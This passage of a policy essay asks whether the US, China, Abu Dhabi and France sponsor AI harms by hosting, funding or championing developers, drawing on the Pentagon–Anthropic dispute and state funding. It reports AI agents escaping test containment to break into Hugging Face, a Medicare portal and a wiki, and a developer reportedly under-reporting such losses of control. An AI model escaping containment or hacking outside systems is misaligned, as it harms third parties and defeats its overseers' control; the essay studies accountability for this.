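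The sums are small for firms of this size. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The defence agreement, if fully spent, would come to about a quarter of one per cent of that. The contracts are good evidence that the government chose to do business with these developers, but they do little to show that the developers could not have managed without it.

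The government's confirmed shareholdings are in firms that make chips and chipmaking equipment. *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies* (Nazzaro, 2026) reports that the department signed letters of intent to give seven companies a combined $874 million in return for non-controlling minority stakes. In 2025 the government took about 10% of Intel in return for roughly $11 billion in subsidies. Senator Todd Young, who drafted the law behind the subsidies, said that Congress never meant it to produce large stakes in companies.

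A 5% federal stake in OpenAI, reportedly under discussion in 2026, would go further. The government would profit when OpenAI grew, which might make it slower to restrain the company. A 5% shareholder does not normally control a firm, so the stake alone would be little evidence that the government was behind any particular decision the company made.

### Washington against Anthropic

The best-documented American attempt to direct a developer concerned how a model was used, not how it was trained. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two because it thought Claude could not yet perform such tasks safely. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an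 "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from anyone who worked with his department. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have let him compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. As the California judge later observed, the threats contradict each other, because the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

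Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. The contractor ban was potentially far more damaging than losing a $200 million agreement. Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, but no court has endorsed that estimate.

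The government used two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | California case | Washington, D.C. case |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Main reason | The government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism | The department reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing authorised work |
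| Effect | Against the broader ban on dealings with Anthropic | The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work |

In California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic. The judge also found that officials kept seeking a contract after the ban and were discussing using a newer model, Mythos. The Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the Washington majority, which reached the opposite conclusion and deferred to the Pentagon's fears. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), those judges thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

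Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The dispute was still open that month, when newspapers expected the government to name Anthropic a national champion.

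Both facts can be true because different departments deal with Anthropic for different purposes. They also show that the government can put heavy pressure on a developer within days. It used that power to loosen Anthropic's limits on dangerous uses, and the dispute did not concern how Anthropic tests or contains its agents.

### Other American limits

Federal limits on what developers train or release are largely voluntary. OpenAI reportedly delayed GPT-5.6 in 2026 because the government asked it to. If so, the government influenced a release without a legal order, though a request is a weaker restraint than a ban because the firm can refuse it. The government's reviews were also voluntary, and the White House would not publish their rules.

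On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed what the White House called an Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Like the limits developers announce for themselves, it may matter mainly as evidence of what the firms thought necessary.

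The Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and unfair business practices, can compel companies to hand over documents. One of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. An investigation could give the government information beyond what developers choose to tell it, though it does not by itself restrain them.

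American states have gone further than the federal government. Since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office, normally within 15 days. Under the law's narrow definition, loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, so an intrusion like the one at Medicare would probably not count unless it met another part of the definition. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

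In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A government may reasonably prefer one national rule to fifty state ones, but Congress had not passed a national rule, so a successful challenge would have removed a restraint without replacing it.

The federal government is much readier to restrain the export of chips. On 16 November, the day it named the 33 consortia, Commerce announced new controls. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes them as aimed at data centres run by third parties. *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that exporters need a licence if an overseas data centre may supply large amounts of computing power to firms from restricted countries. The rule also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand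 and Brazil. These controls determine who gets American computing power, so a developer in California can comply with all of them while testing its agents carelessly.

### China

China's government supports AI through investment funds on a scale that has no federal equivalent in the United States. In May 2024 it set up the third phase of its national semiconductor fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. In January 2025 it added an AI fund of about 60 billion yuan, and in March 2025 officials announced a venture fund meant to attract nearly a trillion yuan over 20 years. That last figure includes private and local money, so Beijing itself will spend less.

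City governments subsidise computing more directly. Under a voucher scheme, a firm rents computing power from an approved data centre and the city pays part of the bill. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of these vouchers in July 2025. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that some local governments had also cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres using Chinese chips. That condition makes the subsidy a form of direction, because it pays firms to give up the American chips many of them would prefer.

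Public bodies also own parts of some developers. Funds linked to the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in the model developer Zhipu in March 2025. In 2021, a government-linked investor took a 1% "golden share" in a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The share gave the investor the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors, so a small shareholding can bring more influence than its size suggests.

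Liang Wenfeng funded DeepSeek, his Hangzhou company, from his hedge fund, and by early 2025 it had taken no outside investment. Its cheap and capable model startled investors that January. State money therefore does not explain DeepSeek's rise, though the company may have benefited from public spending on universities, power and data centres, as American developers have.

The Chinese government took a close interest in DeepSeek once it succeeded. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang in January 2025 and attended Xi Jinping's meeting with business leaders in February. The Financial Times reported in August that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that technical failures had forced it back to Nvidia's for training. If that is right, the government influenced one of a developer's most important technical decisions and delayed a leading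 Chinese company. The report relied on unnamed sources, and "encouraged" could mean anything from advised to instructed.

Evidence about DeepSeek and the Chinese military comes largely from a rival government. An unnamed American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations, and that the company's name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the army and its suppliers. Those mentions alone don't show that DeepSeek cooperated, because it publishes its models for anyone to download. A contractor could install one in an army office without paying or telling DeepSeek.

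China's restraints on developers are older and more formal than US federal ones. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. By the end of March 2025, regulators had accepted filings for 346 services. Under technical guidance issued in 2024, providers should keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse, and make sure it refuses at least 95% of those sampled.

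These rules mainly protect political control, since providers must uphold "core socialist values", but they also cover discrimination, privacy and commercial secrets. They do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public. An internal model like the one that entered the Australian server would therefore not have needed approval in China, just as it needed none in the United States. Licensing lets a government control a product's release, but the government needs other sources to learn what happens inside the laboratory.

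The Communist Party has further ways to influence companies. Chinese company law requires firms to let party members organise within them, and the 2017 intelligence law obliges organisations to assist national intelligence work. Outsiders cannot easily tell when officials use these legal powers. Anthropic was able to refuse its government in public, sue it and win in one court. Few people would expect a Chinese developer to do the same, so the lack of a public dispute is not good evidence that DeepSeek agreed with an order or that it never received one.

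### Abu Dhabi's own developer

The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates, is an example of full state ownership. It is part of the Advanced Technology Research Council, a public body, and develops the Falcon family of language models. It is not a frontier developer, because Falcon models have not matched the best American ones.

Here the government founded the developer, pays for it and can set its aims, so its support and influence are clear. But we can't tell from ownership alone which decisions the government made. Officials may have chosen only the budget and general purpose and left engineers to decide how to train and test a model.

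The institute trained its largest early model, Falcon 180B, on up to 4,096 processors in Amazon's cloud and released it in September 2023. Abu Dhabi owned the developer, but an American company ran the machines. If something had gone wrong during training, the country with the data centre might have been better able to stop it than Abu Dhabi. A terrorist group's host state is the country where its camp is, but an AI developer can have its staff in one country and its computers in another.

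Abu Dhabi has also invested in American developers. MGX, an investment company that the emirate set up in 2024, put money into OpenAI that October and later joined Stargate, the project to build data centres for OpenAI in the United States. This support crosses borders in the opposite direction from American export promotion, and a table that lists states only with their own developers would leave it out.

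### France and Mistral

Public money has helped Mistral AI, a private company founded in Paris in 2023, but the company clearly did not need it to survive. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, joined Mistral's first funding round and the much larger one of September 2025. ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, led the 2025 round, contributing €1.3 billion of the €1.7 billion and receiving about 11% of the company. American funds and Nvidia also took part.

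In February 2025 President Emmanuel Macron told television viewers to download Mistral's assistant, Le Chat, instead of ChatGPT. The French armed forces ministry is also a customer of Mistral and announced a framework agreement with it in January 2026.

The French government has also helped Mistral by resisting regulation. In November 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the general models that other products depend on. They proposed codes of conduct that would initially carry no sanctions. Mistral had lobbied for lighter rules, and one of its advisers was a former French digital minister, Cédric O. France also had a respectable argument that heavy duties would fall hardest on small European firms trying to catch up with American ones.

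France got only part of what it wanted. The AI Act has applied to developers of general models since August 2025, and those whose models pose a "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The main restraint on Mistral therefore comes from the EU, which its host government, France, helped to create but cannot overrule.

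The table marks conduct as confirmed if an official document, a court record or a party's own public statement supports it, and as reported if it rests on press accounts or unnamed sources. The American entries go up to late 2026. Those for China, Abu Dhabi and France mostly describe 2025, and shareholdings in particular may have changed since.

| Conduct | United States | China | Abu Dhabi and its institute | France and Mistral |
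|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Confirmed, with no federal licence for training | Confirmed | Confirmed for the institute, which has also trained on Amazon's cloud | Confirmed |
| Subsidy and finance | Confirmed for chipmakers; unknown whether any developer has had an export loan | Confirmed for state funds and vouchers; unknown for DeepSeek | Confirmed | Confirmed, as public investment |
| Promotion abroad | Confirmed for 33 packages; reported for OpenAI and Anthropic as champions | Unknown for DeepSeek | Unknown | Confirmed at home; unknown abroad |
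| Purchase | Confirmed | Reported for the army's use of DeepSeek; unknown whether it paid the company | Unknown | Confirmed |
| Ownership | Confirmed for Intel; reported talks with OpenAI | Confirmed for other developers; DeepSeek was private in early 2025 | Confirmed, in full | Confirmed, as a minority investor |
| Direction | Confirmed attempt to change Anthropic's terms | Confirmed for content; reported for DeepSeek's choice of chips | Unknown in detail, though the owner has the power | Unknown |
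| Restraint | Confirmed for state laws and the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic; reported for GPT-5.6 | Confirmed for public services; none found for internal training | Unknown | Confirmed, through European law |

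## Which grade fits a state that hosts, subsidises or champions an AI developer

In 2015 Xi Jinping said that governments must not "engage in, connive at or support" online operations that threaten the security of another country. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026), an article on how international law protects AI systems, quotes the line. Xi's wording distinguishes a state that attacks from one that knowingly lets others attack and one that helps them.

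On 8 September 2026, the FBI and two other US agencies accused four Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. According to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), the agencies said the companies had done this "likely with Chinese government awareness". Byman's grades depend partly on whether a government knew.

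No scholar seems to have applied the grades of sponsorship, or the law on harbouring terrorists, to a state that hosts an AI developer. The nearest work, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), argues from human rights law that a state must deal with threats to life arising on its territory, including AI development, even if the people in danger live abroad and no human is behind the threat. But this duty to regulate applies equally whether the state subsidised the developer or ignored it. The grid, the four answers and the verdicts below are therefore a new application of Byman's scheme, and no published author has endorsed them.

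### Kinds of help and kinds of wrong

A terrorist group exists to commit the wrong, so anything that sustains it helps bring about the wrong. An AI developer mostly sells lawful products, so the grade depends on what the wrong is. If the wrong is building a dangerous capability, it is the developer's main business, and a government that deliberately supports that business is an active sponsor. If the wrong is a broken limit or a break-in abroad, it is a by-product of the business, and a subsidy resembles the Saudi grants to charities from which terrorists diverted money.

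The grid assumes that officials knew of the wrong and could have stopped it. If they did not know and had no warning, the state only failed to stop it, however much money it had given the firm. In the last column, nobody chose the harm, so the state is complicit in the carelessness that led to it.

| Conduct | A dangerous capability | A broken limit | Harm to another country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Passive | Passive | Passive |
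| Subsidy | Active | Active if the money pays for the forbidden work, otherwise passive | Active if officials know that the money pays for unsafe tests, otherwise passive |
| Championing | Active if it brings real help, otherwise passive | Active if officials vouch for a limit that they know the firm has broken, otherwise passive | Active if officials help to hide the harm, otherwise passive |
| Purchase | Active if the contract is for the capability itself, otherwise passive | Active if the contract calls for the forbidden work, otherwise passive | Active if officials know that the contract pays for unsafe tests, otherwise passive |
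| Direction | The state's own act | The state's own act | The state's own act, if officials ordered or controlled the operation |
| Ownership | Active, or the state's own act if it uses its control to order the work | As for subsidy, or the state's own act if it orders the breach | As for subsidy, or the state's own act if it orders the operation |

Hosting an AI developer is passive sponsorship of a dangerous capability only on a strict condition. OpenAI uses American courts, electricity and universities, but so does every company in the country, so this is not aid to OpenAI in particular. Officials know that it trains frontier models, and Congress could forbid the training. The company gains from being left alone, because a ban would force it to move its staff and computers abroad. The answer is therefore yes on knowledge, capacity and gain, but no on decision and aid.

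A government that does nothing about the danger is a passive sponsor if its officials believe the warnings, but not if they sincerely dismiss them. The National's *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says* (2026) reports that President Trump has called fears about AI part of a hoax. A government that dismisses the warnings should escape the grade only if it examined the evidence first. Otherwise it resembles the government that left its neighbour's letters about the charity unopened.

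When a state subsidises a developer whose carelessness causes harm abroad, the grade depends on whether and when officials learned of the carelessness. Suppose a government lends a developer $500 million for computers. The firm uses 2% of them, or about $10 million of the loan, for hacking tests, and badly contained agents break into a hospital's records in another country. If nobody in the government knew that the containment was bad, the loan is like a diverted grant, and the state is not a sponsor. If inspectors had reported the problem and the ministry lent the money anyway, officials knowingly paid for unsafe tests, and the state is an active sponsor. If the report arrived after the firm had spent the money, and the ministry ignored it, the state is a passive sponsor.

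Championing a firm can make a state an active sponsor even if the state gives it no money. Suppose a minister assures foreign buyers that a firm never releases a model that has failed its safety tests, and officials then learn that it has released one. If the minister keeps repeating the assurance, he is giving the firm diplomatic backing, which scholars of terrorism count as aid. This also helps with the breach itself, because the buyers would otherwise start asking questions.

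A purchase usually helps a firm less than a gift of the same size, because the firm must provide something in return. A defence ministry that buys an assistant to summarise documents is an ordinary customer. If it commissions a model to find weaknesses in foreign power grids, it has chosen to fund that capability, and anyone who thinks building it is wrong should call the ministry an active sponsor. The ministry may also have a duty of its own. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* argues that a state can be responsible, before anyone uses a military AI system, for failing to ensure during development or acquisition that the system complies with international law.

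### When the state is no longer a sponsor

The scale grades a state's complicity in what others do, so it does not cover the state's own acts. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) applies the ordinary rule to AI: if a state's own organ fields the system, the conduct is the state's, whether a person or a machine carried out the individual action. The agent that entered the Medicare portal belonged to OpenAI, so the United States is not responsible for the intrusion itself. If the agent had belonged to an American army laboratory, the intrusion would have been an act of the United States, even though nobody ordered it.

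Owning shares in a company does not by itself make a state legally responsible for the company's acts, so a 5% federal stake in OpenAI would change the grade very little. Even Abu Dhabi's full ownership of the institute behind the Falcon models would not be enough, unless the institute counted as part of the government or officials had ordered the act.

These grades do not apply to a state's own acts, even when it uses a system from a developer it does not own. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the company's restrictions. If American forces had then used Claude to attack a foreign network, the attack would have been the United States' own act, whether or not Anthropic had consented. The question of complicity would have been about Anthropic's part, as supplier, in what the state did.

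### Four possible answers

The boldest answer is that the United States and China are active sponsors. The argument runs:

1. A state that deliberately helps an organisation is an active sponsor of the wrong for which the organisation exists.
2. Frontier developers exist to build ever more capable AI.
3. Building ever more capable AI by present methods is wrong, because it endangers people who never agreed to the risk.
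4. The American and Chinese governments deliberately help frontier developers.

These states are therefore active sponsors of that wrong. The evidence for the last premise is good for the United States, since the government promotes developers abroad and buys from them. It is weaker for DeepSeek than for Chinese developers with public investors.

The two governments boast about this help, while sponsors of terrorists usually hide theirs. That openness suggests the governments see nothing wrong in helping, but it doesn't show that they are less complicit. In the seventeenth century the English crown openly chartered the Royal African Company, which shipped enslaved people across the Atlantic, and few people today would say that the charter's openness made the crown any less complicit. The comparison is weak because slavery's harm was certain and visible, whereas the harm in the third premise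 is a probability that informed people estimate very differently. The argument is valid, but it will convince only people who already accept that premise.

A more modest answer is that a host state is a passive sponsor of careless testing:

1. Running agents that can hack, without adequate containment, wrongs the people whose systems they enter.
2. The government knows that a developer on its territory does this.
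3. It could require adequate containment, and it does not.
4. The developer gains from being left alone.
5. The government's own aid goes to the developer's business and not to the unsafe tests.

The gain is mostly time. If proper isolation costs $20 million and delays a new model by three weeks, a firm racing its rivals may care more about the delay.

The host government may reply that its law gave it no power to act. Byman accepts legal limits as a form of incapacity, and American law has a gap. Sokhansanj writes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (2026) that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in and that Congress may need to act. According to CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026), lawmakers and lawyers were debating whether to use the existing hacking statute, the Federal Trade Commission's rules or a new law. By late September, members of Congress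 had introduced several bills to regulate AI companies, but none had passed.

This is a weaker excuse than American officials had for leaving the IRA's supporters alone, because a rule that firms must isolate hacking tests would not silence anyone. The government could also have started without a new statute, by writing the same requirement into its contracts and its conditions for export support.

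Some will say that the United States is a regulator that tries and does too little, not a sponsor of either kind. Byman does not count states like Spain that try to stop terrorists and fail as sponsors, and the US government has tried to regulate AI developers. Fried, of the Hudson Institute think tank, lists the administration's restrictions on access to Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI's acceptance of a government-supervised rollout of GPT-5.6. The government also reviews advanced models and has signed an accord with developers.

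Most of this effort concerns what firms release, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were in internal tests. Spain's police, by contrast, were pursuing the group that was killing people. The best defence is that governments usually begin with the part of a problem they can see, and the first public evidence of dangerous internal testing is recent. A federal state should also get credit for what its member states do, since international law holds it responsible for their failures. California's suit against OpenAI therefore counts in America's favour. It counts for less because the federal government has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. However, the suit relies on California's general law of nuisance and unfair competition, which the task force does not target.

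The last answer is that no grade fits. A state can be complicit only in a wrong, and no law or treaty forbids training a powerful model. Nobody in Washington seems to have known of the two intrusions while they were happening, either. The harm was also small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

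A grade that has to wait for the harm could come too late to help prevent a catastrophe. That is a strong reason for a host state to act early, but it does not make the state an accomplice before anyone has done wrong. The duty in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* applies even to a state that has sponsored nobody, so other governments can demand regulation without accusing the host of complicity. This reasoning fits France and Abu Dhabi, where no known intrusion has come from a local developer, but it no longer fits the United States so easily.

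### The United States and OpenAI before and after July 2026

The least disputed wrong in OpenAI's case is running hacking-capable agents without adequate containment. OpenAI told the public on 21 July 2026 that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, so questions about the American government's complicity have different answers before and after that date.

| Question | Before 21 July | From 21 July to late November |
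|---|---|---|
| Did it decide to help? | It helped developers, but nothing shows that it decided to help unsafe tests | The same |
| Did it know? | It knew that models could hack, but nothing shows that it knew of escapes | Yes |
| Could it have stopped the activity? | Probably, by law or through its contracts | Yes, and it now had a reason to |
| Did its own aid reach the developer? | Yes, through a defence agreement worth up to $200 million, but nothing shows that it paid for the tests | The same |
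| What did OpenAI gain from being left alone? | Time and money | Less, because it tightened its own controls |

Before 21 July the United States had failed to stop a wrong that it did not know about, which is not sponsorship. A critic could say it had chosen not to acquire the means to know. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, wrote seven weeks before the disclosure that the government had resisted state initiatives and "punted responsibility to Congress". Kurosaki reports that in the same month an executive order told federal agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of AI systems. Nothing comparable protected other people from those systems. The government's choice deserves some blame, but in June nobody outside OpenAI had good evidence that agents were escaping from tests, so the danger looked less likely than it does now.

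After 21 July the government could no longer say that. Anthropic had the problem as well as OpenAI, revealing on 30 July that its models had broken into three websites during tests. In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, the law professor Ryan Calo said that proving such an incident was foreseeable "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". He was talking about lawsuits against companies, but the point applies equally to the governments that could regulate them.

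The best evidence about what happened next comes from California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, the day the Commerce Department named its first 33 export consortia. According to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported 27 such incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. No court has tested the allegations, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that losing control 80 times does not mean there were 80 successful attacks.

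One of the alleged incidents took place on 20 September, two months after the disclosure, when OpenAI had already tightened its security. An agent escaped from its test environment and reached an outside chatbot. California says that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. The harm was trivial, but the incident suggests that OpenAI's own fixes were not enough, which weakens the argument that Washington could safely leave the matter to the company.

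California also says that OpenAI obstructed its investigation. YAC News reports that the company answered a subpoena with a 14-page letter and no documents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a passage of the complaint that mentions public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The two accounts may describe different stages, but in both, a state with subpoena powers learned much less than it wanted, so a federal government that relies on voluntary reports may know even less. The penalties California can ask for are small. At $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, 80 violations would cost OpenAI $400,000, so an injunction would matter far more than the fine.

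By late November Washington met the knowledge and capacity conditions for passive sponsorship, and OpenAI was still benefiting from the lack of a rule. The remaining question is whether the government was trying. It had voluntary reviews, a voluntary accord and a Federal Trade Commission investigation, but it had not required firms to isolate their tests or report escapes. Four months is a short time for Congress, though the Pentagon had given Anthropic three days to accept new terms. Saudi Arabia cooperated half-heartedly for twenty months after September 2001 before it acted seriously against al-Qaeda.

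Healey's four criteria for judging a bystander also give a mixed result. The risk had become obvious, the government could easily do more to prevent escapes, and the problem had lasted for months. But the harm to other countries was slight, which limits what anyone could demand. On this evidence "inadequate regulator" fits the United States slightly better than "passive sponsor", but it will fit less well with each month that Washington leaves containment to the firms. The grade should change at once if officials knew of the Medicare breach in August and kept quiet, or if agents enter another foreign system through a weakness that Washington knew about and could have had fixed.

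### China

As AP reports it, American agencies accuse Beijing of being aware of the distillation, but do not say that Beijing ordered or paid for it. China could probably have stopped the companies, and the companies gained, since the agencies say they extracted capabilities from some of the most advanced American models. If all this is right, China was a passive sponsor of distillation.

But the wrong is a weak one. The agencies complain that the companies violated American firms' terms of use, and states rarely expect each other to enforce private contracts. China's commerce ministry called distillation a "common practice" and accused Washington of double standards. The ministry has an interest in saying so, but its point about consistency is fair. If awareness implicates Beijing in a breach of contract, then awareness after 21 July implicates Washington in unsafe testing, which has led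 to something more serious.

Nobody has published evidence that a Chinese developer's agents broke into a foreign system, so China has no grade for unsafe testing. If such a break-in happens, Beijing will find it hard to claim surprise, because it has publicly warned of the danger. Martin's *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability. Days later his ministry described how OpenAI's agents had taken over a German programmers' wiki and posted more than 10,000 messages there, according to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026). Chen did not ask Chinese firms to slow down, according to Antena 3's *„Amenință direct securitatea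 noastră”*, a Romanian report of a Financial Times story.

Beijing has also made it harder to argue that it cannot control its AI developers. The Brazilian report *China* (2026) records that, after American executives called for slower development, a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China had put AI under the supervision of national laws and regulations. By claiming to supervise its developers, the government has conceded that it could stop them. However, China's licensing rules do not cover models that a company only uses internally, so the claim is broader than the rules.

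Open models make the timing of any restraint more important for China than for the United States. *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, to help analyse the attack after several American models refused. Beijing promotes such models as an alternative to American ones. China can't recall a model once people abroad have downloaded it, so it can prevent misuse only before the release. A fair grade would depend on what officials knew before the release, not on what someone else later did with the model.

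### Testing the standard for overreach

Calling a state a sponsor whenever it hosts an AI developer and could stop it would make every host state a sponsor. That standard is useless because it does not distinguish between governments. It covers the United States, China, France and Abu Dhabi, and open models would extend it to almost every other country.

The standard in the worked examples requires more. Somebody must have done a specified wrong, and the government must have known of it or had a credible warning. The government must also have failed to use a reasonable way of stopping the wrong, and the developer must have gained from that failure. In November 2026 this standard places the United States near the boundary of passive sponsorship, gives France and Abu Dhabi no grade, and gives China a grade only if distillation is a wrong. These results may be mistaken, but they are not the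 same for every state.

The same standard gives sensible results in aviation, an older industry. A government that licenses airlines is not complicit in every crash. But if it learns that one of its airlines has stopped inspecting its engines, and lets the airline keep flying over neighbouring countries, it is a passive sponsor of the danger to the people below.

A good standard also lets a government improve its grade without closing an industry. Byman complained that countries could hardly get off the American list of state sponsors. If hosting alone earned the grade, the United States could lose it only by banning frontier AI, so the accusation would amount to a demand for a ban, and people who want a ban should argue for it directly. Under the narrower standard, the United States could lose the grade by requiring firms to isolate dangerous tests and report escapes promptly.

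The standard would also be too narrow if it counted a host state as complicit only when the state wanted its developers to harm foreigners. No government would ever qualify, and a state could ignore any number of break-ins without being complicit. When Americans ran guns to the IRA, the US government did not want British soldiers to die, but it was still a passive sponsor.

### What each grade would justify

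Other governments can still ask a host to regulate, or limit what they sell to it, if it has no grade. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes slowing China's AI development, for instance through export controls on chips, and making a deal with it. Neither approach depends on blame. A deal would make the grades more useful, because it would create an agreed limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a deal in which a coalition led by the United States and China limits the scale of training, restricts dangerous research and checks that members comply.

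An inadequate regulator needs practical pressure. Australia could ask Washington to require developers to report foreign intrusions within days, and offer to require the same of Australian firms. Byman suggested an international convention to identify what states must do against terrorism on their territory. A similar meeting on AI testing could decide what counts as adequate containment. Until governments agree on that, any host can claim that its rules are good enough.

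The response to a passive sponsor starts with public criticism and moves to narrow penalties later. Australia might refuse to buy AI services from developers whose host government doesn't require them to report escapes, and would lift the penalty once the host did. So far the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, has spoken of "legal consequences" for OpenAI and not for the United States, which fits grading the United States as an inadequate regulator. Penalties on the company can also add to the pressure on the host, because a developer that is losing foreign contracts has a reason to ask its own government for a credible rule.

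An active sponsor could face broader measures, such as tariffs or a ban on exports of chipmaking equipment. States may already take many of these measures against countries that have broken no law, as long as they keep to their own treaties. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion. Countermeasures are acts that would be illegal if they did not respond to another state's illegal act. Kurosaki, writing about the theft and corruption of AI models, explains that a victim which cannot show that an intrusion was unlawful has only retorsion, or a narrow and contested plea of necessity. Similarly, calling a state an active sponsor of dangerous AI is a moral judgement and does not entitle anyone to break a treaty in response.

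If the act is the state's own, the victim can demand reparation and take proportionate countermeasures. No other result in the grid gives the victim those rights over the intrusion itself.

None of the grades would justify sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system of deterrence in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect preventive sabotage by its rivals. The threat depends on a state's ambitions rather than its complicity, so it would apply to a careful government laboratory and might not apply to a careless private one. A government planning to disable a rival's data centre might call the rival an active sponsor to make the sabotage look like a penalty. The target could well retaliate. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) already urges the United States to commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if anyone attacks its AI industry.

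### Takeovers and the cost of backing down

Byman warned that a passive sponsor under pressure might become an active one. A state that hosts an AI developer could also take the developer over. If other countries blame Washington for whatever OpenAI does, Washington may conclude that it should control OpenAI. The developers' own rules make this easier. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that once a firm classes its models as high-risk and makes their use depend on monitoring and restricted access, the gap between company rules and government rules "narrows sharply".

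The law of responsibility, by contrast, discourages a government from taking over a developer. A government is responsible for the intrusions of a laboratory it controls, but at most for failing to prevent those of a laboratory it doesn't control. An official who feared claims from abroad would therefore regulate the developer rather than run it. Foreign pressure also played no visible part in the American government's most forceful attempt to direct a developer, the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, which was about what the military could do with Claude. Rivalry with China seems a likelier reason for a takeover than complaints from Australia. A takeover for that reason would be bad for the countries at risk, because a government trying to win a race would have little reason to slow down the laboratory's tests.

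Publicly championing a developer probably makes it harder for a government to back down. When the heads of three American AI companies supported a slower pace of development in September 2026, Trump responded with a warning not to kill the goose that lays the golden eggs, as the report on *China* also records, and said that slowing down would benefit Beijing. A government that has recommended its developers to foreign buyers can't easily announce that their testing is unsafe, because the buyers would doubt what they had bought. Beijing is in a similar position. According to Antena 3, Chinese officials used recent talks to warn Washington against banning Chinese open models, so restricting the same models for safety reasons would embarrass Beijing.

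Anthropic's case is not a clear counterexample to this, although the government barred the company from defence work in February and was reportedly about to name it a national champion in November. A government can easily drop one firm when several others can replace it, but a general rule on containment would affect all of them, including those it had just promoted.

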